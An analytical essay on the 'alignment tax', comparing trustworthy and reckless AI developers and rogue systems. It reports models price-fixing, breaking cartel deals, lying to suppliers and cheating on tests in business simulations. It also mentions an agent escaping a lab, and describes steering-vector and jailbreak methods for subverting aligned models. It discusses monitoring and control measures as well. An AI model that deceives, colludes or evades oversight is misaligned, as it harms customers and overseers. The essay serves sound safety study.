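Successive models from one company might make a better comparison than models from rival companies because they are more alike. At first sight, their results suggest that scruples reduce profits. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as more aligned than earlier Claude models but much worse at running the business than Opus 4.7. Opus 5 went back to price-fixing and made more money, while Opus 5.5 gave it up and made less.

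None of these changes is good evidence, though. Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench, a spatial reasoning test where lying doesn't help, so it may have been a weaker model. Andon Labs described it as scared of getting caught, which isn't the same as having scruples. Price-fixing can't explain why Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5 when each played alone, because neither had anyone to fix prices with. The difference, $1,947, is also smaller than the $2,094 margin of error that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5.

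Claude Fable 5 is a counterexample to the idea that less scrupulous agents win. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in the Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start a price-fixing scheme, and that it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make one competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. Yet Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* says that it underperformed in business.

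A single lie can save an agent money. Opus 5.5 was buying soda at $1.35 a can, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price, saving it 35 cents a can, or 26%. It might have saved some or all of that honestly by asking the second supplier for $1.00 without inventing a quote. Andon Labs found that the best models either negotiate persistently or look for cheaper suppliers, and neither requires lying.

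Caution can lower an agent's earnings as much as honesty can, and a model that earns little because it is suspicious may be mistaken for a scrupulous one. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, with $9,628. It had recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it got no wholesale discounts, and it bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more than others for the same goods. 新智元 adds that Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to the model's unwillingness to take risks.

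A cleaner experiment would run the same model under two sets of instructions, one that forbids lying and collusion and one that permits anything. It would need many runs, because the five-run averages on the leaderboard often have margins of error above $1,000, and honesty may reduce earnings by only a few hundred dollars. At $104 a run for GPT-6 Sol, 100 honest and 100 unrestricted runs would cost about $21,000, which any large AI company could easily afford.

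### Repeated play, detection and penalties

Cheating carries unusually little risk in Vending-Bench. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and prices among the things that affect sales, so refusing a refund apparently drives few customers away. The game ends after a year, and a good reputation has no value after that. The Arena's instructions, as quoted in *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, also include a threat to shut down the less profitable agents.

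In a game from July, the models faced little risk of punishment. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 were each buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the management and demanded a fine. The management, an email address that Andon Labs had supplied, always replied that it might or might not act, and it never did.

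If the three sellers share customers equally at $2.15, each earns about 21.7 cents per customer who comes to the location (a third of the 65-cent profit). A seller who undercuts the others by a cent and gets every customer earns 64 cents per customer, but whether undercutting was wise depends on what happens next.

- If the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good, the cheat earns 64 cents once and then nothing. Keeping the agreement would have earned 65 cents by the third day.
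- If the others only match the $2.14, everyone earns 21.3 cents from then on. The cheat loses a third of a cent a day, and it takes about four months for that to cancel the first day's gain.

Opus chose the mild response. On these figures, if a seller cheats on the first day of the year and its rivals only match the new price, it ends the year about 1% worse off than if everyone had kept to the agreement. A seller who cheats in the last four months comes out ahead. Repeated play therefore strongly deters cheating only when the victims notice it and retaliate hard, with enough of the game left for the retaliation to matter.

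Keeping this promise would hardly have been good conduct either, because price-fixing cheats customers and is a crime in the United States. An honest seller could have refused to join and openly charged $2.14. If the others had kept to their agreement, it would have taken all the sales without breaking its word. So counts of broken agreements are a poor measure of scruples here. Andon Labs counted 11 by Opus 5 in the July games, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. One of Opus's was worse than undercutting a cartel, because Opus dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week while both competitors undersold Kimi.

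Detection changes the sum for lies as well. If a lie gains g when it works, the victim notices it with probability d, and being noticed costs f, lying pays on average when

(1 − d) × g > d × f

Suppose the false quote for soda saves $175 on 500 cans, and a supplier who notices the lie stops selling to the agent, which costs it $500. Lying pays as long as the supplier notices less than 26% of the time. A fine of $5,000 would lower that to about 3%. (The order size and both penalties are invented.)

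Better detection of deception may be possible. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) observes that deception in Diplomacy works only if the victim doesn't notice it. It flags proposals that are likely to be deceptive, using the part of Cicero that estimates how much a set of moves is worth to each player. A supplier's AI could use a simpler check, such as asking to see the invoice.

Penalties restrain agents whose owners have something to lose. A company caught cheating can lose customers and end up in court, whereas a criminal can often drop one false identity and take another. Realistic penalties would therefore reduce an honest defender's disadvantage against a reckless developer more than against a criminal.

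### From selling drinks to defending a network

In these contests every player wants the same prize and can make the same moves, so a liar's gain shows roughly what an honest player gives up. In network defence, by contrast, an attacker gains a great deal from emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, but a defender would gain nothing from sending them. Finding flaws, installing patches and reading logs involve little bargaining, so lying to suppliers or customers wouldn't make a defender much faster at them. A trustworthy defender can still use some deception, such as setting up a decoy server on its own network to waste an intruder's time.

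A defender might benefit, for example, from breaking into the attacker's machines or taking over a stranger's computer to trace an attack. Vending-Bench instead measures lies, collusion and unpaid refunds, so it can't be used to estimate how much a defender loses by avoiding such intrusions. MACHIAVELLI does count power-seeking, but only inside stories.

El and Zou's result may matter more to defenders through the market for security products. If a security company trains its AI to win sales from competitors, the AI may learn to exaggerate how well the product works. Customers would then pay for protection they don't get, which would leave them easier to attack.

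It is also unclear how well a model's behaviour in a simulation predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and five days later Andon Labs published its account of the broken agreements. TechFeed attributes the mismatch to different testing methods. Andon Labs' Petersson argues that a model's awareness of being in a simulation is no reassurance, because nobody has established that models distinguish a benchmark from real work as reliably as people distinguish a video game from life. Good behaviour in a simulation may not carry over either, so a defender who buys GPT-6 Astra for its honesty with simulated suppliers would still have to check how it behaves during a real attack.

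## What costs do unrestricted systems bear?

An unrestricted system avoids the alignment tax, but it has other handicaps. In the sum that gives the defender's margin, a criminal's weaker model adds to L, the defender's lead. Other burdens, such as having to hide or losing months to an accident, count as C.

### How far criminals' models trail

Criminals who want AI without safeguards mostly use open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by three to ten months, according to recent estimates.

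Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counting only publicly available closed models. Epoch AI publishes its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies, CAISI in the US and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran their own tests. AISI reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers one of CAISI's evaluations.

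| Open-weight model (2026) | Ability tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, January to May | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | General | 8 months | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2, June | General | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Cyber | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Amazon Ergo, December | General | 6 months | Raschka |
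| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | General | 3 months | Raschka |

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on public ones and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles new work. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12. The revision also changed which skills the index covers, so the private material may not explain the whole increase.

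The gap also varies a lot between tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat every closed model on one coding test. But it scored 34% on a test of scientific research tasks, while the best closed model scored 63%.

The gap can also change overnight. When Artificial Analysis published its October scores, Moonshot had not yet released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best models that criminals could download were 26 points behind the leader. The release on 4 November cut the gap to 12 points on those scores. Raschka put the lag on that date at 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out.

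The lag shows no clear trend over longer periods. AISI measured a cyber lag of 6–10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up on its tests. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

### What the lag means in an attack

A model a few months behind the strongest ones can fail to write working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models achieved the most dangerous result, running any code they chose on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, achieved it for none.

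The same models attacked a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to take over. The strongest closed models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, but Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a criminal who makes ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders and raised no alarms, so the result applies only to small, badly protected organisations.

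Open-weight models also make repeated attempts cheap. Among tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts make up for some of the lag on tasks that a model sometimes completes, but they don't help with the browser flaws that Kimi K3 could never fully exploit. Safeguards hardly slow a criminal down. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again until it complied.

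The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so defenders get the full benefit of the lead only if they have trusted access.

### How large a tax the lead can cover

The lag formula can be turned around to find the alignment tax that would use up a given lead:

T = G^(lead in years) − 1

As before, T is the extra computing power the defender needs, and G is the yearly growth in computing power or in performance per dollar.

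| Defender's lead | 2.5-fold growth | 4.6-fold growth | 13-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 46% | 90% |
| 6 months | 58% | 114% | 261% |
| 9 months | 99% | 214% | 585% |

The best safety training carries a much smaller tax than this. With the invented retry rate used earlier, the tax works out to 7% for SAVeR², which even a three-month lead easily offsets. For DGR it works out to 91%, enough to use up a three-month lead at all three growth rates. A three-month delay before release would also use up that lead, unless it delayed criminals too.

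The developers of open-weight models seem to learn from closed ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract capabilities by training a new model on a stronger model's answers. If the committee is right, a developer that delays a release also delays its imitators, and defenders keep more of their lead. However, the committee wants to penalise this copying, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much copying occurs.

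A better model also protects nobody until defenders use it. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

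Criminals can avoid the lag of open-weight models by jailbreaking a leading closed model, but researchers have found that jailbroken models' answers tend to be less accurate.

### The alignment paradox

*The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, argues that better alignment may make a model easier to turn against its purpose. To avoid bad behaviour, a model has to learn what counts as bad. If training separates good from bad very cleanly inside the model, someone who reverses that distinction gets a model with opposite values and all its other abilities intact.

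The most direct method changes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that it calculates before writing each piece of an answer. For many kinds of behaviour, the states that lead to two opposing kinds of answer differ by about the same amount whatever the question is:

v⁺ ≈ v + c

The article's example is a question about Vladimir Putin. The model's state just before a neutral answer is v, its state just before a pro-Putin answer is v⁺, and c is a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding c makes the answer pro-Putin, and subtracting it pushes the answer the other way. This works more reliably the better the model separates the two kinds of answer. But it requires access to the model's parameters, so an attacker can do it only with an open-weight or stolen model.

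An attacker who can only send requests has to use jailbreaks, such as drawing the model into a villain's role over a long conversation. The article cites research showing that if a model has any tendency to misbehave, a long enough prompt can amplify it without limit. More alignment training reduces the tendency, but according to the article it also improves the model's ability to distinguish good from bad, which makes the jailbreak more effective.

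The attacker can also edit the model's output instead of changing the model. A well-aligned chatbot will refuse to turn a neutral text into propaganda but will readily turn propaganda into a neutral text. An attacker can have it do this thousands of times, then train a second model on the pairs to turn neutral text into propaganda. The article describes a hypothetical autocratic state that has no chatbot of its own and passes a foreign chatbot's answers through such an editor.

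The editing method is a plausible threat when a text's slant causes the harm. It is much less useful for cyberattacks, because a model that refuses to write an exploit leaves nothing to edit. Steering is more dangerous, since a thief with the leader's parameters could use the model's full ability, and L would fall to zero. Yet people can already remove a downloaded model's refusals with some further training, so the paradox only makes an easy step easier. It also doesn't weaken classifiers that run outside the model, and a model that never learned how to build a weapon won't know how after someone reverses its values.

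The article illustrates the paradox with examples but doesn't measure whether better-aligned models are easier to subvert. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and didn't find one. That result gives no sign that leading models are becoming easier to attack, although it is partly due to Fable 5's classifiers.

### A rogue AI without a base

A misaligned AI that has escaped its developer has no company behind it to pay for machines or deal with the authorities. Cotton-Barratt considers this a serious obstacle for a system about as intelligent as a person. It might join forces with a crime syndicate, but he doubts that the two together would outcompete other criminals, who can also use AI.

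A secret research lab would be even harder to set up, because it needs enormous computing power and something like a large organisation, both of which are difficult to hide. A capable AI could steal some of what it needs. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack, the best in seven out of ten attempts. But that network had about 20 machines, and a leading lab uses vastly more.

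If a leading lab's computing power grows 4.6-fold a year, a rogue AI that collected 1% of it would have about as much as the lab had three years earlier. The rogue AI would keep the abilities it escaped with, but it would have far fewer resources for research than the lab and would probably fall further behind each year.

Cotton-Barratt thinks an AI system that stayed inside the lab to steer the work there would need to keep an overwhelming advantage in information, because the lab can switch it off. He expects most failures at this level would do limited damage, short of an existential catastrophe.

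The argument gets weaker as AI takes over more of the labs' research. A system that writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments has more opportunities to steer the work, and people have less time to check each step. Cotton-Barratt's reasons also apply only to systems near human level, and he thinks the greatest danger comes from systems somewhat above it.

### The rogue AI's own alignment problem

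Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a rogue AI might have good reason not to improve itself. Discussions of AI risk often assume that it would, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. But the improved system might not share the original's goals, and it would be too capable for the original to stop. People have the same problem when they build an AI smarter than themselves.

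*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) makes a similar argument from economics. It describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals. To take resources from people, the paperclip AI would have to build and switch on another AI that specializes in gaining power. It would then have to control that specialist, which might use the power for its own purposes, so a paperclip AI that foresaw this might never switch the specialist on.

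Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning its successor. If AI can improve itself before it recognises the risk, it will go ahead carelessly. If it recognises the risk but can't yet align a successor, it has reason to hold back until it can. On a Lawfare podcast, Salib claimed only that the danger is "somewhat lower" than the standard account suggests if AI learns to recognise the risk first.

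Salib, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, argued that it makes little difference whether an AI modifies itself or builds a successor, because the modified AI might have different goals and would then want to keep them. Salib was unsure whether an AI could predict such a change and stop just before it happened. The argument is weaker for improvements that leave the AI's goals alone, such as faster chips or more copies of the same system.

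Working in small steps could also make the problem easier. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation of AI only has to align a slightly more capable one, and that AI may find it easier than people do to interpret another AI's thinking. The essay uses this to support optimism about trusted AI, but a rogue AI could use the same method.

Other writers expect AI to improve itself anyway. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs which can improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with whatever they want. Whether that is worth the risk depends on what the AI can expect if it stays as it is. Suppose that it achieves its goal with probability a if it doesn't improve, and that a successor sharing its goal would succeed with probability b. If a successor with other goals is worth nothing to it, improvement is a good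 bet when

chance that the successor shares the goal > a / b

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rogue AI has a 40% chance of succeeding alone and a 60% chance through a loyal successor. It should want to be at least 67% sure that the successor will be loyal before relying on it. If its chance alone is only 5%, because people are about to find it and shut it down, being about 8% sure is enough. The obstacles that make a rogue AI weak therefore also make it more willing to take a chance on a successor.

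Restraint would also have to be almost universal. If 99 rogue AIs hold back and one doesn't, defenders will still face the improved system. The successor problem also doesn't slow improvement inside the labs, where people decide to build the next model regardless of the current model's preferences.

### What a reckless developer saves and risks

A reckless developer mostly saves time, by skipping safety tests and human approval. It still has to make its model helpful, and with the best current methods it gains little performance by leaving out safety training.

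In return, the developer gets a product that it understands less well. A model that cheats on its tests can look finished when it isn't, and customers may be the first to notice. If the developer also uses the model for research, false reports of success can mislead its researchers for weeks, which may partly cancel the time saved.

An accident can delay a developer by more time than it saved by skipping safety work. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face happened while the company was testing models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI halted work on its most capable models in September after a different agent escaped. Suppose that skipping safety work saves a developer three months, and that a serious accident would stop its work for twelve. Skipping the work then loses time on average only if the chance of an accident is above 25%. A developer that thinks the chance is 10% will be tempted to take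 the risk, but its estimate may well be too low because it has skipped the tests needed to measure that risk.

Liability makes accidents more expensive for a developer, but not enough to make it account for all the harm it might cause. Victims have to prove what caused the damage, which is difficult when an AI acted through several companies' systems. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so others bear most of the cost of a very large disaster. A state that builds its own AI may face no lawsuits.

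### How competition affects spending on safety

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author built a mathematical model of this choice, which the co-author summarises in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. Several developers compete to build a dangerous technology, and each divides its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which improves its position against its rivals. Safety can also become more expensive as performance rises, at a rate set by a parameter, θ.

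The researchers found that when all developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes them safer only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that an equal increase in both kinds of spending raises safety relative to performance. For example, if doubling both budgets doubles performance but raises safety by only 50%, cheaper computing doesn't make developers safer. When θ is high, making computing more expensive improves safety, which is one argument for slowing AI down.

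Safety also depends on how close the race is. It tends to be highest when one developer is far ahead, because that developer can spend on safety without losing its lead. It is lower when competitors are evenly matched, and can be lowest when one has a small lead, because the others may give up safety to catch up. The leading AI companies seem to be either evenly matched or separated by a small lead. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's best model 58 points, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50.

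A large enough subsidy to one developer can raise safety to any level, but a modest one can reduce it. A modest subsidy usually does more good if it goes to the leader, since helping a developer that is behind makes the race closer. Helping the most cautious developer is not always best, because its rivals may take more risks to keep up. It is usually the right choice if its competitor sees almost no danger, but it is unclear whom to help when their beliefs about the danger are closer.

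In these results, the size of the alignment tax depends partly on competition. A trustworthy developer with a long lead can take full safety precautions, whereas one with a short lead is under pressure to cut them and become a little more reckless. The co-author thinks that changing the price of computing, for everyone or for chosen developers, isn't a very promising remedy. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better, because it rewards safe behaviour directly. The model's only bad outcome is a disaster, so we can't use it to judge whether smaller accidents and lawsuits would eventually make a reckless developer more careful.

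### When the leading system is misaligned

Most of these handicaps disappear if the most capable AI in the world is misaligned and still working for its developer. Its job gives it access to the developer's machines, code and staff, so it doesn't need to steal computing power or set up a secret lab. If it helps build the next model, it can try to pass on its own goals, using methods and equipment that the developer paid for.

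If the most capable model is itself the threat, defenders have to rely on a weaker one that they trust. Suppose the strongest trusted model is five months behind, its alignment tax sets it back another month, and the need to stay hidden slows the misaligned system by two. The defender's margin is −5 − 1 + 2 = −4, or four months behind. If the developer hasn't released the misaligned system, outsiders may be further behind than comparisons of public models suggest.

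A company could narrow the gap by using a rival's best model to inspect its own. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models were a point apart in October, so either company could in principle have used the other's with almost no loss in ability. But companies are reluctant to show each other their code, and two models built by similar methods may be misaligned in similar ways.

The misaligned system's remaining burden is secrecy, which people can make harder to maintain while they still control the machines. They can limit what the system may touch, give it tasks with known answers to see whether it cheats, and have a weaker model check every action. Checking an action is often easier than thinking of it, so a weaker model can catch many harmful actions, though not sabotage it can't recognise. People can also switch the system off, but only if they notice the problem in time and are willing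 to give up their best model, possibly while a competitor keeps using one just as good.
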